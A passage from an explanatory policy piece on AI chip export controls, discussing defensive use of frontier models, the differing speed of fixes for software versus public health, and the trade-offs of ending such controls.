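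If dangerous models come to run on ordinary hardware, defence becomes the main option. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that developers with the most compute will keep building stronger models and can use them to prepare countermeasures before weaker developers catch up. Governments would then need to control only the frontier as it moves, rather than contain each older capability indefinitely. In an early example of such defensive use, the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025.

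Software suits this approach because a company can send a fix to millions of users within days, though hospitals, power stations and small firms often take much longer to install it. Defences against biological attack would take longer still, since they may require new vaccines or better ventilation. A six-month delay might therefore be long enough to secure a browser but far too short to prepare a public health system. No fix would stop a government from using AI to watch its own citizens.

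The last option is to end the control. The case for this is strong once rivals can get equivalent hardware at little extra cost, because the control would then lose exporters sales and take up officials' time for no benefit. Ending it too early is risky because a government can tighten a rule again but cannot take back chips it has already let a company sell. A rival that has to pay more and wait longer for smuggled hardware is also still at a disadvantage. Officials could end the limit on speed and still require a licence for any chip meant for weapons work, as they did for computers after 2006.
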